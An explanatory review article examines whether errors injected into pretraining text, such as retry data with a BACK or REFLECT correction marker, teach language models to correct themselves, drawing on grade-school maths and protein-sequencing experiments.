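# Whether errors injected during pretraining teach a model to correct itself

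## What injecting errors means and what is in dispute

Error injection means deliberately adding wrong tokens or wrong steps to a language model's training text. A program inserts them into correct text, usually a worked solution to a problem, and most often puts the correction straight after. Several research groups report that their models do better on new problems after training on such text, but they disagree about why. The most obvious explanation is that a model learns to correct itself by reading many corrections. Another is that text whose errors keep changing is harder to memorize, which can improve a model on its own. A third possibility is that the model learns to fix only the injected errors.

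### How a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits, or symbols. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, so that the token which really does come next in the training text gets a higher probability. The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens it is

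$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position t. Each term measures how improbable the model found the true next token. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, use this per-token average. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write the same objective with the sign turned round, as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise. The formula has no term for truth. If the training text contains "2 + 2 = 5", lowering the loss means raising the probability of 5.

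In pretraining, the first and usually by far the largest stage of training, a model starts from random parameters and learns from a large amount of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, more specific dataset, either changing all the parameters or freezing them and training a small addition, as the widely used method LoRA does. Both stages can use the same loss, so a researcher can inject errors in either. "Pretraining" need not mean training on a web-sized corpus. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrain on program-generated school maths problems. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, pretrain on a single task from protein chemistry.

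Most of this work relies on chain of thought, which is text that sets out intermediate steps before the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe these steps as "non-answer tokens". They hold partial results and leave room for a correction, and readers discard them at the end. A model that may output only the final number cannot write that the previous line was wrong. Protein models could not note an error either, because their vocabulary consists of twenty amino acids, so Zhang and colleagues had to add a token for doing so.

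### Correct prefixes in training, the model's own afterwards

In the loss formula, $x_{<t}$ comes from the training text. The training program feeds in the true token at each position, regardless of what the model would have predicted there, which is called teacher forcing. During generation there is no true text, so the model continues from its own output, including its mistakes. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) gave an early account of the problem in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They explained that one bad token can put the model in a state unlike any it visited in training, where it has no guidance about what to do next. This weakness is usually called exposure bias. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out that people use the two terms interchangeably, although teacher forcing is the cause, if there is one, and exposure bias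 is the symptom.

Suppose a model trained only on correct sums writes 39 + 36 = 65. Its training data contained no wrong lines, so it has never seen one followed by a second attempt. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) makes the strong claim that this kind of training treats every earlier step as right, so the model never learns to recover and keeps reasoning from the flawed line. Ordinary text is unlikely to teach recovery either because, as Ye and colleagues observe, writers delete the mistakes they notice and publish only the corrected version.

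The mismatch is better established than how much damage it does. Errors may compound as the text gets longer, though *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questioned whether they do. Either way, error injection responds directly to the mismatch by adding wrong prefixes to the training text, followed by good continuations.

### Memorisation, and how the loss reveals it

Injected errors may also affect a different problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers train models on the same text repeatedly. Zuo and colleagues date this change to about 2024. Before then, most language models made only one full pass, or epoch, through their data.

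A model that reads "39 + 36 = 75" fifty times can lower its loss by learning how addition works or by memorising that 75 follows those particular tokens. Memorisation means fitting the particular training pairs instead of a rule that holds for new ones. The training loss falls in both cases, so to distinguish them, researchers compute the average loss on text held out of training, called the validation loss. Both losses fall as long as the model is learning something general. When the training loss keeps falling but the validation loss starts to rise, the model has begun to fit particular examples at the expense of the rule.

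The validation loss then forms a U when plotted over training. The upturn marks the point where memorising starts to raise validation loss more than it lowers it, though memorising may have started earlier. *FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a set of invented documents for studying this, interprets the curve as evidence of a period in which memorised facts and style can still help on new text. Zuo and colleagues add that a model can keep a low loss on a passage it has trained on without being able to recite it, and that verbatim recitation is mainly a privacy concern.

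Regularisation is any change to training that improves results on new data by making memorisation harder. Adding random noise to the input can do this. If injected errors work as noise, validation loss is a natural way to check for the effect.

Validation loss is a poor measure of self-correction. Researchers ordinarily compute it with teacher forcing, as in training, on clean text that contains no mistakes for the model to correct. A model can therefore reach a lower validation loss without ever correcting anything.

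### Self-correction and whose error it is

Correcting a mistake requires finding it and then changing the output. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate abilities, which work on injected errors more often calls error detection and error correction. A model may have one without the other. It can identify a mistake and then repeat the same wrong step, or it can fail to notice a mistake that it would be able to fix.

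In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use "self-correction" for anything from a model revising its answer unaided to one revising it after feedback from a search engine or code interpreter. They also distinguish correction after a response is complete from correction during generation. Claims about injected errors concern the narrow case in which the model, without tools or a second prompt, detects its own error while it is still writing and replaces the wrong step with a right one. Since a model cannot erase a token it has already written, the replacement has to come later in the same text.

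An error is the model's own if the model generated it (the technical term is "on-policy") and injected if a program added it. An injected error can still appear inside the model's answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) inserts a wrong statement into the model's half-finished answer and lets the model continue, then puts the same statement in the user's message for comparison. The statement in the answer looks like the model's own mistake, even though the model might never have made it.

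### Three ways an error can enter the data

A program can inject an error into the sum 14 + 25 + 36 + 12, worked in three steps, by dropping the carry in the second step, so that 39 + 36 comes out as 65. There are three ways to build training text from this error. In the table, "targets" are the tokens whose log-probabilities enter the loss before any masking.

| Form | What the model reads | Targets | What loss masking would remove |
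|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 14 + 25 = 39. 39 + 36 = 75. 75 + 12 = 87. | The same text | Nothing |
| Wrong step, marker, right step | 14 + 25 = 39. 39 + 36 = 65. Ah! I made a mistake. 39 + 36 = 75. 75 + 12 = 87. | The same text | "39 + 36 = 65", or only "65" |
| Wrong token in the context, clean target | 14 + 25 = 39. 39 + 36 = 65. 75 + 12 = 87. | 14 + 25 = 39. 39 + 36 = 75. 75 + 12 = 87. | Nothing: "65" is never a target |
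| Wrong step left standing | 14 + 25 = 39. 39 + 36 = 65. 65 + 12 = 77. | The same text | "39 + 36 = 65", and "65 + 12 = 77" if the mask covers what follows from the error |

Ye and colleagues use "retry data" to mean text that gives a wrong step, then a correction marker that signals the mistake, then the right step. Their marker is a special token named BACK. Zhang and colleagues use a reflection token, and *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain words in the table.

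Retry data carries an evident danger, which Ye and colleagues raise themselves. The wrong step is part of the text, so lowering the loss raises the probability of writing it. Loss masking is the standard remedy. It gives each position a weight $m_t$, which is 0 for the tokens to leave out and 1 for the rest:

$$L_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

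The masked tokens are not training targets, but they stay in $x_{<t}$ for every later position, so the model still conditions on them. Wu and colleagues keep them there so that the model can form an internal representation of what an error looks like. They mask the whole wrong step, while Zhang and colleagues mask only the single wrong token, which in their data is the whole error.

Ye and colleagues also ask whether masking might defeat the purpose of injecting errors. If the loss excludes both the error and the marker, the model might simply learn the correct solution, as it would from clean text. The training would still differ, because the model would learn to produce the right step after a wrong one, and clean text never contains that prefix. But the model would have no training in when to write the marker. The loss must therefore include the marker for the model to learn to signal an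 error, and the right step for it to learn the repair.

Chen and colleagues use the form with a clean target. Their program replaces some of the input tokens at random and leaves the targets unchanged. In the example, the model must predict 75 at the end of the second step, then reads 65 in that place, and must still begin the third step with 75. It never gets a marker and never writes a correction. It practises predicting the right continuation from a context that may contain errors, which also changes what the best possible prediction is. Chen and colleagues call the substituted tokens plausible but incorrect. That seems generous, since the program draws them uniformly from the whole vocabulary, and an unrelated word such as "umbrella" would be a more typical replacement for 75 than 65.

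When a wrong step is left uncorrected, nothing in the text marks it as wrong. Without masking, training makes the model more likely to produce the error. Masking only the second step still leaves "65 + 12 = 77" as a target, which trains the model to continue from a mistake, the habit that retry data should break. Such text is still useful for comparison, because if a model improved after training on it, the improvement could not have come from seeing corrections.

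Studies also define the injection rate differently. Ye and colleagues use the chance of an error at the start of each solution step, Zhang and colleagues use the share of sequences that the program alters, and Chen and colleagues use the share of tokens. A rate of 50% can therefore describe very different text in different studies.

### The competing explanations

Ye and colleagues hold that a model pretrained on retry data learns to detect and replace its own wrong steps as it writes. They attribute its higher accuracy to these corrections, which keep errors from reaching the answer.

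According to the regularisation view, which Chen and colleagues apply to random noise in general, corrupted text changes from one pass to the next, so the model rarely has to make the same prediction twice and cannot rely on memorised pairs. On this view the correction is incidental, and a model could improve without ever correcting itself.

Wu and colleagues argue that the model learns to fix injected errors but that this skill transfers badly to the errors it makes itself. Such a model would seem good at self-correction when tested on injected errors, but would leave many of its own mistakes uncorrected.

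All three can be true at once, to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues claim the first two. They report that their models learn to correct themselves and that the changing errors also keep the models from "memorizing fixed input-output mappings". Wu and colleagues disagree with Ye and colleagues only about a model's own errors, and their view is compatible with regularisation.

Researchers had trouble telling these effects apart even before error injection. Bengio and colleagues trained models partly on their own predicted tokens instead of the true ones, and for one task they could not say whether the benefit came from less overfitting or from a smaller gap between training and generation. *Generalization in Generation* suggests that the two are hard to separate because people who train on contexts other than the true ones expect this to regularise the model anyway. A better score after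 training on errors is therefore consistent with all of these explanations. To separate them, an experimenter has to count how often a model corrects its own errors, or remove the corrections from the data and see whether the gain remains.

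## The view that models learn to correct: grade-school maths

The best evidence that injected errors can teach self-correction comes from experiments on school maths that Ye and colleagues posted in August 2024. A shortened version appeared at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They pretrained some models on correct solutions and others on retry data, giving each the same number of tokens. They then tested the models on problems longer than any in the training text and counted how often the models corrected themselves while solving them.

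The models were small even for 2024. Ye and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, a design from 2019, with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters. They changed how it encodes word positions and trained it from scratch on only these problems. They doubt that anyone will pretrain a commercial model on such data, but they wanted to control all of the training data because nobody knows how many maths problems are in a corpus taken from the web, or whether the test problems are among them.

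### Maths problems written by a program

GSM8K is a standard collection of school maths problems, with only about 7,500 for training. In an earlier paper in the same series, Ye and colleagues built an imitation called iGSM, in which a program writes both the problems and the solutions, so the supply is unlimited. The program starts from a dependency graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that depends on it. It turns the graph into English sentences, each describing one quantity, then shuffles them and asks for one of the values. Some quantities have no sentence. To find the number of backpacks in a school, for instance, the solver has to multiply the number of studios by the number of backpacks in each.

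All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23, so 17 + 13 = 7. With only 23 possible numbers, even a small model can memorise the sums, and nearly all the remaining difficulty is in deciding what to compute and in which order.

A short problem of this kind, with simpler names than the real ones, might say that each red shelf holds 9 more books than each blue shelf, that each blue shelf holds as many as a green and a white shelf together, that each green shelf holds 17, and that each white shelf holds 13. How many books does a red shelf hold? With one injected error, the solution in the training text would look like this:

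> Define green shelf's books as g; so g = 17. Define red shelf's books as BACK. Define white shelf's books as w; so w = 13. Define blue shelf's books as b; so b = g + w = 17 + 13 = 7. Define red shelf's books as r; so r = 9 + b = 9 + 7 = 16. Answer: 16.

The second sentence is the error, because a solver cannot work out the red shelf before the blue one. After naming the quantity, the text cancels it with the correction marker BACK and moves on to one that can be calculated. Every wrong attempt in the training data ends at this point, so no wrong value enters the solution, and the data contains no mistakes that come to light several steps later.

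Ye and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of arithmetic operations in the solution. Their medium set has up to 15 operations in training and 20 to 23 in the out-of-distribution tests. Their hard set has up to 21 in training and 28 to 32 in the tests. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, solved 70% of ten-operation problems in an easier version that used arithmetic modulo 5. It solved between 37% and 57% of problems with 11 to 20 operations, compared with about a third for always answering zero.

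A template is a solution with its names and numbers removed. Ye and colleagues estimate that there are at least 7 billion templates for medium problems with 15 operations and at least 90 trillion for hard ones with 21. They split the templates so that no test problem shares one with a training problem. A program checks every line of the model's solution, so a right answer reached by wrong steps counts as a failure.

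### What the model's internal state shows after a mistake

Models trained on clean iGSM solutions mostly fail by starting to compute a quantity before they have worked out its inputs. This is the same mistake as the one with the red shelf in the example, but a model trained on clean text has not learned to write BACK, so it must carry on.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the mistake leaves a trace in the model's internal state. They used a probe, a small classifier that detects one property of that state, to predict whether a given quantity could be computed next. Over all quantities, the probe was right about 99% of the time, even on problems with 32 operations. When the model had just named a quantity that was not ready to be computed, the probe classified it correctly in about 60% of cases. Ye and colleagues call this a "regretful" pattern and conclude that the model often "knows" it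 has made a mistake. They suggest that the information becomes available only once the model has written the full name and its attention shifts to the actual computation.

The same group had interpreted these figures differently a month earlier. In that paper, Ye and colleagues reported that the probe was right on 57% to 77% of first mistakes, depending on the test set, and argued from the low figures that the mistakes happen because the internal state wrongly marks the quantity as ready. Both interpretations fit the data. In roughly 40% of mistakes, the internal state agrees with the error, so nothing in it could prompt a correction. In the rest, it contains a usable warning sign, but a model trained on clean text doesn't use it. The 60% is also less impressive than the 99% suggests, because most quantities are easy to classify and the mistakes occur at the hard ones.

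The probe needs very few trainable parameters, so Ye and colleagues say that error detection is almost present already after clean pretraining. However, training the probe on the medium set took half as much text as pretraining. A second version with somewhat more parameters reached the same accuracy with 0.25% as much text.

### Regenerating a step when the probe finds an error

Ye and colleagues also use the probe to remove errors as the model writes, in a procedure they call "retry upon regret". The model has still read only correct solutions. After each sentence, the probe checks whether the quantity was ready. If not, a program deletes the sentence and the model writes another, sampled at random from its probabilities, with at most ten retries per solution.

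This helped only a little. On medium problems with 23 operations, where the question comes after the problem statement, accuracy rose from 78% to 80%. Beam search, a standard method that keeps several partial solutions and favours the most probable, reached 79% when it kept 32. Ye and colleagues then replaced the probe with a perfect detector, which their program can supply because it has the dependency graph. Accuracy rose to 85%, and to 87% when they allowed 50 retries.

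A detector that is 99% accurate does so much worse than a perfect one because the 99% is its accuracy across all quantities. Regeneration depends on catching the model's actual mistakes, and the detector misses a large share of them. Even the perfect detector left 13% of the problems unsolved. Regeneration deletes the failed attempt, so the model starts again from the same text, and a systematic mistake is likely to recur. The earlier probing results suggest that many of the mistakes are systematic.

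### Pretraining on retry data

For the main experiment Ye and colleagues moved the errors into the pretraining text. At the start of each solution step, the program inserts a wrong quantity and BACK with probability r, the injection rate. It then draws again with the same probability, so a step can collect several wrong attempts. On average a step has

$$r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

of them, which is a quarter of an attempt at a rate of 0.2 and one full attempt at 0.5. The program picks each wrong quantity at random from those that cannot be computed yet.

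Two choices in the comparison put retry data at a disadvantage. Every model read the same amount of text, about 39 billion tokens for the medium set, and wrong attempts use up tokens, so models trained at a higher error rate saw fewer problems. These models also used a learning rate that Ye and colleagues had tuned for clean data.

The table gives their results for medium problems with 23 operations, again with the question after the problem statement. Retries are the average number of times the model wrote BACK per correct solution. In the masked runs, the loss excluded the tokens of the wrong quantities.

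| Injection rate (per step) | Accuracy | Accuracy, masked | Retries | Retries, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean text) | 77.7% | – | – | – |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 78.5% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.5% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 87.8% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 | 90.6% | – | 0.59 | – |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 94.8% | 2.86 | 0.34 |

When the question came before the problem statement, accuracy rose from 78.3% on clean text to 94.5% at a rate of 0.5. On hard problems with 32 operations, it rose from 84% or 85%, depending on the order, to about 94%. Each figure is based on 4,096 problems, so the random choice of test problems accounts for well under two points. Differences between training runs could matter more. Ye and colleagues trained each model with two random seeds, tested it with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token) and with a four-way beam search, and reported the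 best of the four results. The dip at 0.4 suggests that such figures can vary by a few points, which is far less than the 16-point gain.

Training on the wrong steps in retry data did no measurable harm to accuracy, so masking them was unnecessary. Averaged over all the test sets, masked and unmasked models scored within 0.2 points of each other at every rate where Ye and colleagues tried both. Masking did reduce the number of retries at the highest rate, from 2.86 to 0.34.

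The model rarely retried a step when trained with an error rate of 0.2. Ye and colleagues report an average of fewer than 0.3 retries per problem, even for long problems, and their figures are consistent with this except on one altered test set, where the average was 0.38. If retries had been as frequent as in the training text, a solution of a dozen steps would have contained about three.

iGSM solutions compute only the quantities that the answer depends on, and models trained on clean text learn to do the same. Models trained on retry data also did this, carrying out at most about 0.01 unnecessary operations per correct solution on the 23-operation problems. In a harsher test, the program takes a finished problem and changes the quantity to be found. On the hard set of that test, the average was 0.52 unnecessary operations after clean training and 0.58 after training on retry data with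 an error rate of 0.5. These counts evidently exclude cancelled attempts, so "shortest" refers to the computation and not to the length of the text.

### Why training on errors does not breed them

A model can make few mistakes even when half the steps in its training text begin with one, because each wrong option can still be less probable than each right one. Suppose that at some step two quantities are ready and eight are not, and that the injection rate is 0.5. The two right options share a probability of 0.5, so each gets 0.25. The eight wrong ones share the other 0.5, so each gets 0.0625. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly and always takes the most probable option will choose a right one every time.

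In general, with c right options and w wrong ones, greedy decoding avoids the error as long as

$$\frac{1-r}{c} > \frac{r}{w}$$

At a rate of 0.2, this holds whenever there is more than one wrong option for every four right ones. At 0.5, it requires more wrong options than right ones. At that rate, a model that copied the training distribution perfectly and sampled in proportion to the probabilities would start half its steps with an error. Ye and colleagues therefore limit the claim to generation at low temperature, which favours the most probable tokens. They compare it with their earlier finding that a model trained only on ungrammatical sentences can still write grammatical ones at low temperature.

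The calculation treats each quantity as a single choice, but the model writes names token by token, so the probabilities of wrong options that begin with the same words add up. If five of the eight wrong quantities began with the name of the same school, that opening would have a probability of about 0.31, more than either right option. Greedy decoding would choose that opening and could then produce a mistake. This may partly explain why the unmasked model at a rate of 0.5 retried almost three times per correct solution. The masked model had no such tendency towards the wrong names.

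### Cheap errors that need no understanding of the problem

In the main experiment, the program uses a dependency graph to identify which quantities are not ready to be computed, so the errors it injects are always real errors. Ordinary maths text has no such graph, so Ye and colleagues also tried two ways of making errors without one.

In the simpler method, the program takes a quantity from a later step of the same solution, inserts it early, and follows it with BACK. The program does not need to understand the text to do this, so BACK may cancel a valid step. In the shelf problem, for example, the green and white shelves are both ready from the start, so the white one would be a valid first step. The other method inserts any quantity that the problem mentions and the solution has not used yet, including ones the answer does not depend on. It takes slightly more work because the program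 has to identify the quantities in the problem statement.

| Source of the injected errors | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities known not to be ready | 90.6% | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| A later step of the solution | 90.1% | 91.0% | 61.1% |
| Any unused quantity in the problem | 81.6% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

These are unmasked results on the same 23-operation problems, for which clean training gave 77.7%. At low error rates, borrowing a later step works nearly as well as a perfect error. Ye and colleagues describe this in a slide as a win for the "dumber" idea. *RetrySQL*, a 2025 paper on generating database queries, adopted the method of borrowing later steps.

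At a rate of 0.5, the method's accuracy drops to 61%, well below clean training, and to about half on hard problems with 32 operations. Two things probably contribute. First, the later step inserted as an error comes from a list that shrinks as the solution proceeds. When only one later step remains, it is as likely as the correct one, and greedy decoding can write and cancel it repeatedly. Second, the training text cancels good steps. This second problem seems to matter more, because masking lowered accuracy further, to 44%. In the masked runs, BACK is still a target even after quantities that were ready, so the model can learn to reject correct work. Ye and colleagues found that models trained on either kind of easily generated error retry more often than those trained on perfect ones.

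Their own explanation for the success at low rates is that the borrowed steps discourage the model from skipping ahead. This would prevent errors, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the benefit comes from repairing them.

### Did the corrections produce the gain?

The injected errors are unlikely to have helped by reducing memorisation. The program generated new problems throughout training, so problems rarely repeated and the model had little to memorise. The model trained on clean text also solved 99.9% of new problems of the lengths it had trained on, so there was little sign of overfitting that regularisation could have reduced.

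Noise might still have helped by discouraging shortcuts that work for 15 operations and fail for 23. Retry data also makes solutions longer. A 15-operation solution with many cancelled attempts has as many sentences as a much longer clean one, so the model gets practice at something closer to the test length. Ye and colleagues did not separate this effect from the others. Longer solutions cannot explain the whole gain, though, because retry data also helped on problems no longer than the training ones. At 15 operations, accuracy rose from 99.1% to 99.9% at a rate of 0.2, a drop from about 37 failures in 4,096 problems to about 4.

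The pattern of retries is better evidence for learned correction. If BACK marks real mistakes, the model should write it more often where mistakes are more likely. The failure rate of the clean-trained model shows where that is:

| Operations | Failures after clean training | Retries per correct solution, rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| 20 | 8.0% | 0.10 |
| 21 | 11.6% | 0.11 |
| 22 | 15.5% | 0.17 |
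| 23 | 22.3% | 0.22 |

The two columns rise together. Their similar size is partly luck, because at other injection rates the model retries more or less often, and on the hard set retries run at up to twice the failure rate. Retries are also far more common in wrong solutions. At 23 operations, wrong solutions averaged 1.82 retries, about eight times as many as correct ones. If the model had only learned a verbal habit of cancelling steps, we would not expect it to do so mostly on the problems that are hard for it.

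There are also enough retries to account for the gain. At a rate of 0.2, about 92 of every 100 solutions are correct, and together they contain about 20 retries. If each retry was in a different solution and that solution would have been wrong without it, corrections would account for 20 correct solutions, more than the gain of 14 over clean training. At 0.1, the same calculation gives up to 14 corrected solutions for a gain of 13. At 0.05, it gives up to 5 for a gain of 6, a shortfall that rounding and the selection of the best run could explain.

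But more retries do not always mean higher accuracy. The masked model at 0.05 wrote enough retries to save 6 solutions in 100, but its accuracy rose by less than one point. At 0.5, masking removed nearly nine tenths of the retries, and accuracy rose slightly. Most of the unmasked model's retries must therefore have repaired mistakes that its own training had encouraged. These were still self-corrections, but a model trained on clean text might never have needed them.

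Retry data could also raise accuracy without correction at test time. Each cancelled attempt shows that a certain quantity could not yet be computed at that point, which clean solutions never show explicitly. A model could use these examples to learn the order of dependencies better and so make fewer mistakes. This would be neither self-correction nor protection against memorising. The success of borrowed later steps fits this explanation well, since they also carry information about the order of steps.

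The comparison with regeneration leaves the same question open. A clean-trained model with a perfect detector and 50 retries reached 87% on the 23-operation problems, while the model trained on retry data at 0.5 reached 94% with no detector. The retry-trained model's corrections may be better than random regeneration, because the failed attempt stays in the text and the model can avoid repeating it, or the model may make fewer mistakes to begin with.

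Setting BACK's probability to zero during generation would be a simple way to tell these explanations apart. If accuracy then fell from 92% to about 78%, the corrections would account for the gain. If it stayed close to 92%, the model must have learned to avoid the mistakes. Ye and colleagues report results for greedy decoding and beam search, but only with BACK available. They also do not report how often each model's first attempt at a step was wrong, which would answer the question almost as well.

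*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) describes a comparable check in a system where a separate verifier, rather than the language model, decides when to backtrack. When the model continued without backtracking from the places where the verifier had called for it, its accuracy was much lower, so the backtracking itself helped.

Even if a ban on BACK confirmed the corrections, the result would cover a favourable case. The injected errors match the model's own most common error, naming a quantity too early, and the correction always comes at the same point in the sentence. Ye and colleagues also found that light fine-tuning on the same data barely raised accuracy, and Wu and colleagues later saw little transfer from synthetic errors to a model's own in their fine-tuning experiments. The close match between injected and own errors may partly explain why the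 pretraining result was so strong. Ye and colleagues did not test pretraining with a deliberately mismatched error, such as a slip in arithmetic, which iGSM was designed to make rare.

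## Protein sequencing: lower validation loss, few corrections

Ye and colleagues generated new maths problems throughout training, so their models had little to memorise. Zhang and colleagues, who posted their results in December 2025, pretrained models to identify short stretches of protein, and those models read a fixed set of laboratory measurements 30 times. They put retry data into the training text and credit the gain in accuracy to both self-correction and reduced memorisation. Judging by their own figures, though, corrections seem to account for only a small part of the gain.

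### Reading a peptide from its spectrum

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds, each written as a letter. To find out which proteins a sample contains, a laboratory cuts them with an enzyme into short chains called peptides and puts these through a mass spectrometer. The instrument measures the mass and charge of a peptide, breaks copies of it into pieces, and records a spectrum, a list of peaks. Each peak gives the mass-to-charge ratio of one kind of piece and the intensity of its signal. When two pieces differ by a single amino acid, the gap between their peaks gives that amino acid's mass.

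Laboratories usually compare the spectrum with a database of known peptides, but this doesn't work for peptides that aren't in the database. *De novo* sequencing works out the amino acids from the spectrum alone. The main difficulty is that some pieces leave no peak. Two neighbouring amino acids have the same combined mass in either order, so without a peak from a break between them, it is hard to tell which comes first.

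Zhang and colleagues used a transformer, the network design behind most language models. Its encoder processes the peaks, and its decoder writes the amino acids one at a time. The design follows Casanovo, which Yilmaz, Fondrie and colleagues (2024) compare to machine translation in *Sequence-to-sequence translation from mass spectra to peptides with a transformer model*. Casanovo has about 47 million parameters, learns by teacher forcing, and writes each peptide backwards, starting from the end called the C-terminus. Yilmaz and colleagues found that it does worse on longer peptides because wrong amino acids accumulate as it writes. The ability to correct itself should therefore help a model on this task.

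The training data consist of about 30 million spectra of human peptides with known sequences. Zhang and colleagues tested on a standard benchmark with spectra from nine species, including mouse, yeast, tomato and several microbes.

### Two ways of choosing the wrong amino acid

The table shows how Zhang and colleagues' program might alter one of the peptides in their paper, in the order the model writes it. REFLECT stands for their correction marker.

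| Version | Training text |
|---|---|
| Clean | R M N F Y G F L |
| Random amino acid at the third position | R M W REFLECT N F Y G F L |
| Amino acid from later in the peptide | R M Y REFLECT N F Y G F L |

In the random scheme, the program picks a position and inserts any of the twenty amino acids there, followed by the marker and the correct amino acid. About one time in twenty, the inserted amino acid is already correct. Zhang and colleagues keep these cases because they want the model to learn that it may also confirm an answer.

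They worried that random errors would be too easy to spot, so in the second scheme the program takes the wrong amino acid from later in the same peptide. This imitates a common mistake on this task, writing two neighbouring amino acids in the wrong order. The maths experiments used a similar method, borrowing later steps.

The injection rate is the share of sequences that are altered, and each altered sequence gets only one error. For peptides of eight amino acids, a rate of 90% therefore means roughly one error for every nine amino acids.

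The program injects new errors each time it assembles a batch, so the same peptide rarely appears in the same form. This matters because the data contain many repeats. Yilmaz and colleagues report that the collection includes up to 100 spectra for each combination of peptide and charge, so over 30 passes a model could have to write the same eight-letter peptide 3,000 times. The random scheme alone can turn that peptide into 152 different sequences with a real error.

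The loss excludes only the wrong amino acid. When the model generates a sequence, a program deletes every REFLECT and the amino acid just before it, leaving an ordinary peptide.

### Higher precision in every species

The table gives averages over the nine species, calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results with greedy decoding. Whole-peptide precision is the share of predicted peptides in which every amino acid is right.

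| Pretraining data | Amino-acid precision | Whole-peptide precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.4% | 52.1% |
| 60% of sequences altered, random errors only | 76.6% | 56.2% |
| 60%, both kinds of error | 78.0% | 58.7% |
| 90%, both kinds | 78.8% | 59.9% |
| 99%, both kinds | 78.3% | 58.7% |

Every model pretrained with both kinds of error outperformed the one pretrained without errors in all nine species. But fine-tuning on random errors barely changed whole-peptide precision.

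The published results contain several apparent misprints, one of which affects the size of the gain. The clean model's whole-peptide precision on rice bean appears as 65.2%, its highest for any species, although its amino-acid precision there ranks fifth of the nine. *Bidirectional Representations Augmented Autoregressive Biological Sequence Generation* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, gives only 58.9% for Casanovo with beam search, even though scores are higher with beam search for the other eight species. The true figure is probably 56.2%, with the first two digits swapped in print. The clean average would then be 51.1%, and the gain at an injection rate of 90% would be 8.8 points instead of 7.8.

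The other reporting mistakes matter less. For the species listed as "C.bacteria", the printed improvement is 0.9%, but the improvement calculated from the adjacent scores is 18.6%. A second row labelled 90% must be the 99% run. The clean model's average amino-acid precision is listed elsewhere as 70.4%, a point below the average of its nine scores. A stray label on the row for random errors, "6 AA/PEP", is harder to interpret. It could mean six altered amino acids per peptide, which would contradict the description of one error per sequence.

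Zhang and colleagues also call their reflection model the state of the art, but its best whole-peptide score is 61.7%, using beam search. The group's earlier paper reports higher scores on the same benchmark for three other systems: 62.1% for ContraNovo, 63.8% for PrimeNovo and 65.4% for the group's own CrossNovo. This undermines the state-of-the-art claim, but not the comparison between clean and altered training data.

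### Too few corrections to explain the gain

Zhang and colleagues counted how often their models used the marker and what happened next:

| | 60% rate | 90% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs containing REFLECT | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Uses that fixed an error | 13.6% | 12.7% |
| Uses that kept the same amino acid | 63.2% | 67.8% |
| Remaining uses | 23.2% | 19.5% |

The first three rows are their figures, and the last is what remains. If each output that contains the marker uses it once, the share of sequences in which the 90% model repaired an error is

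$$0.045 \times 0.127 \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. Whole-peptide precision rose by 7.8 points. Even if every repair made the whole peptide right, repairs would explain less than a tenth of the gain. Put differently, about 40% of the model's peptides were still wrong, so it rescued at most about one in 70 of those it would otherwise have missed.

The assumption that each output used the marker only once matters little. Outputs that used it several times could contain more repairs, but a repair could still have happened in no more than 4.5% of outputs. Even if the model had corrected every one of these peptides, the gain would exceed the corrections by more than three points. The calculation assumes that Zhang and colleagues counted the markers on the same benchmark, or at least on similar spectra, which they do not specify.

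The net benefit may be smaller still. In the remaining 19.5% of uses, or about 0.9% of outputs, the model changed its answer without fixing an error. It either replaced one wrong amino acid with another or replaced a right one with a wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues do not separate the two. If about two thirds of these changes replaced a right amino acid, the model's corrections had no net benefit.

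In the maths experiments, at most injection rates, the models wrote roughly enough retries to account for their higher accuracy. In protein sequencing, they clearly made too few corrections to explain the higher precision. More than 95% of the outputs contain no correction, so precision must have risen mainly in those.

The model rarely wrote extra tokens, which also weakens a theoretical argument in the paper. Zhang and colleagues argue that a language with a marker can express more than a language with only amino acids, and that extra tokens give a model more steps of computation and somewhere to store intermediate results. That may be right in principle, but a model can only benefit from extra tokens when it writes them.

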